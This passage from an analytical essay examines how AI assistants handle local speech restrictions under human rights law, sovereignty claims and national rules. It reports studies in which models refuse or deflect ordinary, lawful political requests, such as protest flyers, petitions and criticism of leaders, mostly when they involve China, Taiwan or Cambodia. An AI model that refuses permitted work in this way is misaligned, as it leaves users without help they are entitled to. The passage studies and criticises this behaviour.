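Mutua and the Bangkok governments both complain that economic, social and cultural rights receive less weight than civil and political rights. Mutua notes that the human rights movement counts someone tortured by the state as a victim, but not someone who starves in a famine. One result supports this complaint, since all the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. They may have learned a similar ranking from their training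 text. However, they also readily accepted limits on property and free movement, which the study counts as civil and political rights.

A model's country of origin is not a reliable guide to whether its answers respect human rights either. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy et al., 2026) put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration to three American models and to Fanar, Qatar's national model. Expert annotators judged that 10.2% of Fanar's answers contradicted the Declaration, compared with 11.2% for ChatGPT, 35.8% for Gemini and 42.1% for Grok. But Fanar gave no usable answer to 12.5% of the questions, often because its provider had filtered the response, while the American models almost always answered. Most of the researchers also have a conflict of interest, because they work at the Qatari university that developed Fanar.

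The grading illustrates Kausikan's point that people can agree on a right and still argue about its meaning. Grok and Gemini both gave answers that supported detaining someone who had made credible public death threats. Raad and colleagues marked both answers as violations of the ban on arbitrary arrest, though many democracies treat such threats as crimes. A company that trained an assistant to score well on this test would teach it one contestable reading of the Declaration.

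### Legitimacy from inside a culture

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born scholar of Islamic law, accepts universal standards but thinks outsiders can't secure lasting respect for them. In a 1992 essay on cruel and degrading punishment, An-Na'im argued that people are more likely to respect human rights they see as supported by their own traditions. In An-Na'im's view, members of a culture should therefore reinterpret those traditions through debate with each other, then look for common ground with other cultures. Outsiders can support this debate but shouldn't try to dictate its result.

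An-Na'im tested the method on a difficult case, the amputation of a thief's hand, which the Qur'an prescribes. He concluded that reinterpretation could greatly restrict this punishment but was unlikely to abolish it as a matter of Islamic law. A supporter of human rights may find that unacceptable. Internal debate can also take generations, and people suffer the punishment in the meantime.

The method suggests how AI assistants could adapt answers to a culture without withholding anything. A user in Cairo who asks about blasphemy laws could get an account of how Muslim scholars disagree about them, in addition to the wording of a UN treaty. The method also gives a reason to oppose restrictions on political and religious argument. People can't reinterpret their culture together if the law forbids them to discuss it, or if their AI assistant presents only the official view.

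In "The Relative Universality of Human Rights" (2007), the American political scientist Jack Donnelly tries to say where variation should stop. He argues that modern states and markets threaten people's dignity in similar ways almost everywhere, and that human rights are the best protection anyone has yet found. He does not claim that every culture has always believed in human rights. On his view, it matters little that the idea first developed in the West, because the threats have spread too. An assistant that a government can quietly adjust for millions of people looks like another threat of this kind.

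Donnelly separates the broad concept of a right from particular conceptions of it and from the ways countries implement it. He expects near-universal agreement on concepts and allows the most variation in implementation. Kausikan could accept much of this scheme, but he and Donnelly would still disagree about a law against insulting a king, which one person might call a local way of implementing free expression and another a denial of the right. The scheme doesn't settle that disagreement, so someone still has to ask what harm the law prevents and whether a milder law would prevent it, as the three-part test requires.

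### How much local variation the law already allows

Human rights law allows more local variation than its relativist critics sometimes suggest. The clearest example is the protection of public morals, one of the aims listed in Article 19(3). Two international bodies have taken different views of how far this aim allows for local values.

The European Court of Human Rights set out the more permissive view in Handyside v. United Kingdom (1976). Richard Handyside had published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren that included a frank section on sex. A British court convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the seized copies destroyed. The book was on sale in Denmark and several other European countries, but the European Court found, by 13 votes to 1, that the United Kingdom had not violated his freedom of expression.

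The judges could find no uniform European conception of morals. They thought national authorities, being closer to the life of their countries, were generally better placed than an international court to decide what morals required, so they left states a margin of appreciation. This margin concerns who is in the best position to judge, not whether morality itself is relative, and the Court kept the final say. In the same judgement it held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

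The UN Human Rights Committee at first took a similar view. In Hertzberg v. Finland (1982), several people complained that Finland's state-controlled broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. The broadcaster relied on a law against publicly encouraging "indecent behaviour" between people of the same sex. The Committee found no violation because public morals differ widely and have no universally applicable common standard, so in its view national authorities needed "a certain margin of discretion". It also noted that a broadcaster can't control who is listening and that minors might be harmed.

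The Committee later moved away from that view. In a 1994 case about the Australian state of Tasmania, it refused to accept that moral issues are exclusively a domestic concern. In General Comment No. 34 (2011), it rejected both the margin of appreciation and morals drawn from a single tradition. It also said states must interpret restrictions based on morals in light of universal human rights and non-discrimination.

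The change was decisive the following year in Fedotova v. Russia (2012). Irina Fedotova had displayed posters near a school in the Russian city of Ryazan, one of which declared that homosexuality is normal. A court fined her 1,500 roubles under a regional law against "propaganda of homosexuality" among minors. The Committee accepted that protecting minors can be a legitimate aim, but it found a violation because Russia had not shown why it needed to restrict speech about homosexuality and not speech about heterosexuality, or about sexuality in general.

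The Committee did not come to recognise a universal code of sexual morals in the 30 years between the two decisions. A country can still have stricter rules than its neighbours about explicit material, for example, if it has reasons that people outside a single tradition could accept and the rules don't single out a group. A relativist can fairly object that this excludes the most important case, a society that wants to preserve a tradition because it is its own. The law gives members of that society a right to live by their tradition and argue for it, but not to silence people who disagree.

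The European Court defers to national authorities, and a company has to decide how far to do the same. A company knows less about most countries than an international court does, which is a reason to defer on matters such as nudity or swearing, where local reactions are hard to predict from abroad. But the European Court can later review the decisions of the authorities it defers to. When a company defers to a government that no independent court can overrule, nobody checks whether the restriction protects public morals or just the people in power.

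## The sovereignty critique

A sovereignty claim is about who gets to decide. Its defenders can accept that free expression is valuable everywhere, and even that a particular ban is foolish, and still hold that only the state concerned may keep or repeal the ban. Authoritarian governments, elected legislatures and campaigners against colonialism all make this claim, but for different purposes.

### The case in international law

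Article 2 of the UN Charter (1945) treats all members as equal sovereigns and bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Customary international law also forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that this rule protects matters each state may decide freely, such as its political and cultural system, and that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion. Article 1 of the ICCPR recognizes all peoples' right of self-determination, by which they "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development".

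Rules about what people may say about their rulers, religion and history are arguably part of a country's political and cultural system. If a foreign government may not dictate them, it seems odd to let a foreign company do so. People in Jakarta or Lagos can't vote out the managers of an American AI company, and they may have no practical way to challenge its rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI cannot be governed "by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

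International law supports a state's freedom to regulate AI assistants, but it doesn't treat an assistant's unwelcome answer as unlawful intervention. The rule against intervention binds states, and a company that answers a question coerces nobody. The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, who may disagree with their governments.

The complaint about accountability is stronger, but it applies to excessive restrictions as well as to excessive freedom. For example, no Thai voter or court had a say when Claude refused to write a flyer about the King of Thailand for a user in Australia.

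### China's rules at home

China's government has developed the state's version of the claim in great detail. Its 2023 Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop models without offering them to that public. Article 4 bans inciting subversion or separatism, harming the nation's image, endangering national security, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. It also addresses discrimination, commercial misconduct, other people's rights and the accuracy of answers.

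A national standard in force since 1 November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under "socialist core values" and nine under discrimination. Developers prepare three banks of test questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Subjects | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
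| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, image, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among others | At most 5% refused |

These minimums are much lower than the numbers Ball and Hackemann report, but a regulator can ask for more. Although the standard is officially a recommendation, its stated uses include the filing and registration of services, so a developer that wants to launch has good reason to follow it.

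The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". They must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting prohibited content and update it weekly. They must also announce and enforce a rule suspending users who repeatedly enter such content, so people can lose access because of what they ask.

Because the standard limits refusals, a developer can't pass by having its model refuse every political question. The model has to answer ordinary questions about China's political system without harming the national image. The standard therefore favours models that answer political questions readily but stay within the official line, which users are less likely to notice than a refusal. In principle, the limit also weakens the incentive Liu and colleagues describe, where firms refuse too much because nobody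 punishes them for it. But developers build their own question banks, so a cautious one could fill the third bank with easy questions.

The case for respecting these rules is better than it first appears. China has published them, they apply to services for people in mainland China, and no foreign company has to offer a service there. Some of the listed risks, such as incitement to terrorism, would justify restrictions in most countries. A government may also reasonably worry about foreign control of a technology that can shift public opinion. The US Congress showed a similar worry in 2024, when it passed a law to ban TikTok in the US unless its Chinese owner sold it.

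Vagueness is the main legal weakness. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, write that Chinese officials and courts interpret terms such as "social order" and "social morality" broadly, which gives them wide discretion. They ranked China last of six major AI powers for protecting free expression in AI. Both work for an organisation that promotes free speech, and someone who gave more weight to public order would use different criteria. But their point about discretion doesn't depend on the ranking.

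Users also had no representative among the organisations that drafted the standard, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry. The government claims to decide on behalf of the Chinese people, but they can't vote it out, and a ban on harming the nation's image can cover the complaints they would make in asking for different rules.

### China's proposals for the rest of the world

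China wants other countries to adopt sovereignty as a principle of AI governance. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) called on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". It also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025) put sovereign equality first among five principles that China proposed at the UN.

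On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China says WAICO will complement the UN's work, while *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes it as a push to shape global governance outside the UN system.

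Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama worry that China will use such bodies to export censorship. Their evidence is mostly China's record at home and its earlier efforts to influence internet standards. The Foreign Ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no rules about what an AI assistant may say, so it's too early to tell whether they are right. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) also leaves open whether the organisation will bring genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

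WAICO had 37 members by August 2026, according to SESEC, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Cambodia. Thirty-two of them are parties to the ICCPR. Joining WAICO does not release those states from Article 19 of the covenant, even if they favor China's emphasis on sovereignty.

### When an elected government asserts control

An elected government has a stronger claim to speak for its people, because they can remove it. Brazil is a good test of this argument. Its constitution protects free expression, but false claims about its 2022 presidential election helped lead supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, to storm Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in January 2023.

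In 2024 Brazil blocked the social media platform X, which had refused to ban several accounts that the authorities accused of spreading election misinformation. X came back after complying with the court's demands. The sovereignty argument is persuasive here because a Brazilian newspaper can appeal against a court order but can't ignore it, and X's American owner had no better claim to do so. The same would be true of an AI company that defied a similar order about election falsehoods.

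However, a Supreme Court justice ordered the block, not the legislature. In 2025 the Court also held that a law shielding internet platforms from liability for users' posts, unless a judge ordered the posts removed, was partly unconstitutional. Brazil's elected legislators had therefore chosen a more permissive rule than the Court's. A court may have good reasons to overrule them, but a company that complies with the ruling can't say it is simply respecting the voters' choice. An AI bill that Brazil was debating in late 2025 would have a clearer democratic basis, but Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama fear that its vague duties for high-risk systems would lead companies to restrict more than the law requires.

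In India, a dispute arose over an AI assistant in February 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had characterised policies of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian rules. Soon afterwards the government issued an advisory telling companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable AI models, then dropped that requirement within weeks. Parliament had not voted on the advisory, so it had much less democratic authority than a statute.

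A law passed by an elected government can still violate Article 19, as the Human Rights Committee found in the case of Quebec's law on French-only signs. Voters can elect a government that silences a minority or makes itself harder to remove. A company has more reason to defer to a restriction when a legislature has openly debated it, independent courts can review it, and opponents remain free to campaign against it. A law against false information about polling dates could meet all three conditions, but a ban on calling the prime minister a fascist would fail the last one.

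### The anti-colonial version

Scholars and campaigners in the Global South, roughly the poorer and formerly colonised parts of the world, are more concerned about private power. In a 2019 article on "digital colonialism", the sociologist Michael Kwet used the example of South Africa to argue that American companies dominate other countries by controlling software, hardware and network connections. On this view, a country can be formally independent and still depend on decisions made in California.

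In *AI Governance from the South*, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) apply this argument to AI. Their brief summarises a meeting of researchers and civil society groups in New Delhi in February 2026. They argue that companies and institutions in rich countries make most of the decisions about AI, while communities in the Global South often suffer the worst consequences. Public services adopt AI systems under standards that others have set, on infrastructure that private companies control. Most governments can't afford to build a rival system at that scale. This dependence limits their freedom to regulate, because a state is in a weak position to impose conditions on a supplier it can't replace.

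A right to ban a product may be of little use to a small country that rejects an American assistant, because its only alternative may be a Chinese one. Xi Jinping appealed to such concerns in July 2026, when he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" (李 (2026), in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). But the brief's objections to concentrated private control apply to suppliers from any country.

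The remedies in the brief are mostly economic and include competition rules that apply before a company has done harm, fair access to computing power and data, and support for public and academic developers. The groups also want states to remain able to shape the terms on which people use essential digital infrastructure. An authoritarian government could cite that demand to justify censorship. The groups guard against this by calling for public accountability and rejecting private control that undermines human rights, but the brief would be stronger if it addressed abuse by governments as directly as abuse by companies.

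The anti-colonial argument can also count against a local restriction. British rulers added a sedition offence to India's penal code in 1870 and used it to jail Mohandas Gandhi. Independent India kept the offence for decades. If an assistant declined to criticise the government because of such a law, it would be enforcing a rule that the British wrote to protect themselves from Indians.

### Which states accepted Article 19

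The simplest reply to a sovereignty claim is that the state agreed to the limits. Making a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty, and a state can't use its domestic law to excuse breaking one. This reply works only for states that joined the ICCPR. The second column of this table comes from the Dutch government's record in the Treaty Database, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, and the third draws on the Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017).

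| State | Status under the ICCPR | Relevant reservations or declarations |
|---|---|---|
| China | Signed in 1998 but never ratified; the treaty applies in Hong Kong and Macao | Not a party for the mainland |
| Saudi Arabia | Neither signed nor joined | Not a party |
| United Arab Emirates | Neither signed nor joined | Not a party |
| Thailand | Joined in 1996 | None on Article 19; a declaration on self-determination |
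| Cambodia | Joined in 1992 | None on Article 19 |
| Turkey | Ratified in 2003 | None on Article 19 |
| India | Joined in 1979 | Applies Article 19(3) in line with its own constitution; a declaration on self-determination |
| Brazil | Joined in 1992 | None |
| United States | Ratified in 1992 | None on Article 19; a reservation on Article 20, which covers war propaganda and incitement to hatred |

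Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey therefore have no general sovereignty defence against the three-part test, though they can still dispute how it applies. The Human Rights Committee's general comments carry weight but are not binding, and a government may honestly believe that its law against insulting a king is necessary for public order. But it has accepted a duty to justify that law, and calling the law an internal affair does not meet that duty.

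A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the legal effect of part of a treaty when it joins. It may not contradict the treaty's object and purpose, so the Committee considers a general reservation to freedom of expression unacceptable. As of March 2017, ten states had made reservations or declarations about Article 19. Nine were European, and several of their statements concerned broadcasting licences or the political activity of foreigners. India's matters more here because its constitution permits reasonable restrictions on speech to protect friendly relations with foreign states, an aim missing from the ICCPR's list. India might rely on this reservation to defend a law that made assistants refuse to insult a neighbouring country's leader.

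India's declaration on self-determination makes its own sovereignty claims harder to defend, because it limits that right to peoples under foreign domination and excludes "sovereign independent States". On that reading, an Indian government couldn't invoke Article 1 against Google unless it called the company's influence a form of foreign domination. Several other governments objected that the declaration was too narrow.

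China has signed the ICCPR but not ratified it, so it has a duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. This is much weaker than a duty to comply with each article, and it would be hard to show that a particular rule for chatbots breaches it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE haven't signed the ICCPR, so they don't have even this duty. But both have ratified the Arab Charter on Human Rights (2004), which protects the right to seek, receive and impart information across borders and permits restrictions for aims much like those in the ICCPR. The Charter also requires people to exercise this right in conformity with society's fundamental values, which gives governments much more room to restrict it.

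### Does custom bind the others?

Customary international law could fill the gap. It consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. It binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject, except perhaps those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Nearly every state accepts that customary law prohibits torture and slavery, but it is more doubtful whether it protects freedom of expression.

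Those who consider freedom of expression part of customary international law point out that the Universal Declaration and most national constitutions protect it, and that more than 170 states have joined the ICCPR. Governments that censor usually claim that their restrictions are lawful exceptions, which suggests that they accept the right in principle.

Sceptics reply that custom depends on what states do, and many states punish peaceful criticism. Even the Human Rights Committee left freedom of expression out when it listed ICCPR rights that it considered customary in General Comment No. 24 (1994), though it included freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Custom may still forbid a state to abolish free expression altogether, but there is much less evidence that the whole three-part test has become customary law. China could therefore reject the test as a legal obligation without denying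 that free expression is a right.

This matters less for companies than it might seem, because the UN Guiding Principles ask them to respect the rights in the ICCPR even where the local government has not joined the treaty. China and Saudi Arabia were both members of the Human Rights Council when it endorsed the Principles. Their endorsement did not mean they accepted Article 19, but it makes it harder for them to call the Principles a Western imposition. An American company that applies the test in the UAE can say only that it is following the standard expected of companies, not that the Emirati government has broken a promise.

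### What a state can ask of a foreign company

Suppose that custom doesn't bind China and that its government may lawfully ban any assistant it likes. Two objections to a company's compliance remain.

A state's authority over its territory doesn't entitle it to limit what people elsewhere can learn. The principle of sovereign equality supports this objection, because a restriction that reaches users in Brazil affects a country with its own legislature. China's Global AI Governance Initiative requires suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty, which counts against exporting models built not to discuss Tiananmen as well as against American interference. How often restrictions spread this way is an empirical question.

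The other objection is that a government's power to ban a product doesn't oblige a foreign company to build a censored version. A government may be entitled to stop a foreign newspaper at the border, but that doesn't oblige the newspaper to print a special edition praising the government. Sovereignty protects the state from outside coercion but doesn't give it a claim on the work of foreign engineers. A company that declines to build a censored version leaves the state's authority intact, because the government can still block the global version or commission a local one.

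Defenders of sovereignty can fairly respond that a company that continues to earn money from a country's users while ignoring its laws is claiming an exemption, rather than declining to take part. They might add that an assistant can become so important to schools and hospitals that threatening to remove it puts pressure on the whole country. This second point has some force in countries that have come to depend on one supplier. But the state's right to legislate doesn't settle what the company owes the people who rely on it, and those people may want the uncensored version.

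The objection is weaker when a restriction has a good justification. If Brazil's Congress, after an open debate, required assistants to correct false information about voting, a company would have little reason to refuse beyond the cost. Brazil and China have the same power to ban, so the difference has to come from the law's content and how the country made it.

### Pressure from Washington

Governments accused of censorship often reply that the United States does the same. Their best recent example is President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks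 for them or can readily see them.

The order remains in effect, and agencies have been writing it into contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory. The memo includes template language for contracts and requests to vendors, which officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets purchasing rules for many federal contracts, took a softer line after Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies criticised parts of its draft (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, effective on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models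 answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the company fixed the problem.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama find the order's rhetoric much worse than its rules. The opening attacks one side's ideology, but the rules are largely reasonable, apply only to models the government buys, and let vendors comply mainly by disclosing information. Both writers worry more about pressure outside formal rules. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta had loosened its content policies in January 2025 in response to his threats against Mark Zuckerberg.

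The comparison with China is partly fair. In both countries, officials decide which political content counts as a defect in a model, and developers have a financial incentive to agree. A company that sells the same model to the government and to the public may prefer to adjust it once for everyone, and the purchasing rule would then affect people who never agreed to it.

But the differences are large. China's rules apply to the assistants its public uses, while an American developer can ignore the executive order by giving up federal contracts. American courts can also strike down restrictions on speech, as a federal judge did with California's law against political deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of candidates and officials).

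American hypocrisy would not justify Chinese censorship, but it is still a problem for American companies, because a company that objects to Beijing's demands on principle while quietly accommodating Washington's isn't applying a principle. The United States has been a party to the ICCPR since 1992, so its demands are subject to Article 19 too. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that states should wherever possible avoid restricting the rights the treaty protects, even where the treaty permits restrictions. A developer could quote that declaration the next time an American official complains, without citing any law, that its assistant is too critical of the president.

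## Whether local restrictions stay local

Spillover, the effect of one country's restriction on users or subjects outside that country, is hard to defend under any of the four positions on local restrictions. Someone who thinks companies should obey local law would have an assistant follow Australian law in Australia, where a flyer against the King of Thailand is legal. A cultural relativist who objects to outsiders imposing their values on Thais has the same reason to object when Thai rules bind Australians. A defender of sovereignty who gives Thailand the final say over its own territory has to give Australia the same. Supporters of the human rights position also object, because Article 19 protects information "regardless of frontiers".

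A government might answer that text crosses borders, since a flyer written in Brisbane can be on phones in Bangkok within minutes. That gives Thailand a reason to act against people who distribute the flyer in Bangkok, but no authority over what an Australian may ask a computer to write.

The positions still differ on restrictions that affect only users in the country that requires them. But if restrictions routinely spread beyond that country, a company that follows local law has to show that it can prevent this. Most of the evidence on how often restrictions spread dates from 2026.

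### The Oversight Board's study

The flyers about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were part of a larger study of ten jurisdictions that the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The Board classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because they have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. It classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive because they have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

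The researchers picked four targets in each jurisdiction: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution (such as the House of Lords or the Chinese Communist Party) and the government in general. They sent ten models seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times. Excluding 476 technical failures, this produced 13,524 responses. Software classified each response as a refusal or a fulfilled request, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

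Two of the seven requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. Calvert notes that the rate for China was 45%. The models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, perhaps because a flyer can bring people out to protest.

The averages conceal large differences between models. These are some of the refusal rates for critical material:

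| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Two models never refused, so a developer can evidently build a commercial model that doesn't apply these restrictions abroad. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests whichever group the country belonged to, so its refusals don't follow any country's speech laws.

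The other five requests showed no overall difference in refusals. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether the user should support the government, and the models refused 41% of these for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. The other two asked for a justification of violence against the authorities or a limerick endorsing it. The models refused 94% of these for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. So the models were not simply avoiding all discussion of repressive governments.

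When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments, but also more likely to tell them not to protest against restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick advised against supporting any of the restrictive governments, usually citing human rights, yet it also said in all five countries that there were no good reasons to protest. Concern for the user's safety would explain that combination better than sympathy for the regimes. The reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive ones. The DeepSeek models, by contrast, said there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities whenever they answered that question.

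### Taiwan and Turkey

Taiwan protects free speech well and has no enforced law against criticising its leaders, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. The Oversight Board found the largest gaps between Taiwan and the other four permissive jurisdictions in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 47.5% for the other four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively, including four of five requests for flyers about Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te.

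No Taiwanese law explains this, and Beijing's rules may not either, since China's government is unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Lai. More likely, the models learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, whichever side a request favours.

Turkey prosecutes people who insult the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five requested flyers about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Both refused all five about King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. Llama wrote four of five about the Saudi crown prince and none about Xi Jinping. A model that applied each country's law would not produce this pattern. The laws predict refusals on average, but they poorly predict what one model will do in one country.

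### Limits of the study

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine why the models behaved as they did. It used only English and few prompts, and it reached the models through cloud services, so people using the companies' own apps may get different answers. It also compared two groups of five places that differ in much more than their speech laws. For example, protesting is more dangerous in the restrictive group, and the web probably has less English text attacking the King of Cambodia than attacking Donald Trump.

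The flyer request also gave no sign that the user was in Australia. It began "There is a protest in" and then named the country, so a model could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Thailand and risked a prison sentence. The Board warns that people planning a rally in Brisbane against events in China might get less help, but it didn't test that request. An Australian user still got the refusals, so the effect did cross a border. But some refusals may have resulted from a wrong inference about the user's location, which a developer could correct more easily than a general tendency to refuse criticism of Xi. Repeating the test with the protest in Brisbane would show how much the assumed location matters.

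The companies might have been able to clarify some of this, but the Associated Press wrote to several of them and had no immediate reply when it published *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026). The companies have released newer models since March 2026, and the Board cautions that its results may not apply to those models.

### Moving the same request to another country

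A request about Thailand and a request about Britain differ in many ways at once, which weakens comparisons between countries. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues in September 2026 wrote requests that were identical except for the names of two cities and a government. In one example, a user wanted to organise around a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. The invented towns show whether a place name alone makes a difference.

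There were 216 of these political requests, covering 18 topics. Half asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition, boycott or strike, and half for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it. All of them described peaceful, lawful activity. The team put them in English to ten models. Four came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) and four from Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max). The other two were small models with downloadable weights. This table shows how often each group refused:

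| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small, downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Because nothing else in the request had changed, the mention of China must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the Oversight Board's, although it covers only one restrictive country.

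The American models matter most for spillover because no Chinese rule obliges an American company to refuse an English-language request from someone outside China. Yet these models refused almost a quarter of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Three of the four are newer than any of their developers' models in the Board's study, so the problem persisted in later releases. As in the Board's study, though, the requests placed the activity in China, and the models might have refused because of the risk to a user there.

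### Organising and criticising

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. A government can learn from complaints, whereas a crowd can threaten it. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models. These are their refusal rates, averaged over all three settings:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
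|---|---|---|
| Research or writing alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Refusals rose by 27 points on average when a request asked for help to organise, and by 15 when it opposed the government. The Chinese models refused to help people rally for the government more often than they refused to help one person write against it. For 12 non-political requests, organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

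The American models were also more cautious about organising, by about 14.5 points, but whether it supported or opposed a government made more difference for them. The regression results imply an increase of about 7 points when it supported one and about 22 when it opposed one.

The Chinese models still refused over 40% of requests to write criticism alone, more than the pattern on social media would suggest. Mistaking criticism for mobilisation does not explain these refusals. When the researchers asked the same four models to classify the requests, three completed the task and correctly labelled 95% of the criticism-only requests as involving no mobilisation. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many requests about organising in China.

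The researchers repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points. The gap between requests set in China and abroad remained but shrank by about 42 points, partly because the models deflected more requests instead of refusing them. They deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, against 2% in English, by pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified answers. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap again, though not to its size in English. The team describes its coding of the Chinese answers as preliminary. Even so, auditors who count only refusals will miss much of the help that the models withhold from a Chinese speaker in Toronto or Singapore.

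### A narrow subject and a wide audience

In an observational study, Pan and Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese. Models from China refused between 10% and 60% of them, while other models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology alone doesn't explain it. Whether a question was in Chinese or English affected refusal rates much less than whether the model's developer was Chinese or foreign. An English speaker who uses a Chinese model outside China therefore meets much of the same restriction as a user in Shanghai.

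Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 responses were refusals. The team describes the restrictions as mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience, and some providers had much higher rates for home-country figures. This pattern concerns the people the models were asked about, so the restrictions may still affect users abroad. A reader in Cairo who asks a Chinese model about a Chinese dissident may get the same censored answer as a reader in China, even though the model talks freely about Egyptian politicians.

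Restrictions can therefore be narrow in subject and wide in audience, unless a company confines them to users in one country.

### How state media gets into a model

Refusals are only one way for a government's restrictions to travel. A country that jails independent journalists leaves more of the reporting to official outlets, and models then learn from whatever is on the web. No rule about AI is needed. Waight and colleagues investigated this in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026:

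| Study | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open training collection for text matching Chinese state-scripted or curated news | 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive of that news | The models completed 3–10% of them, at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text |
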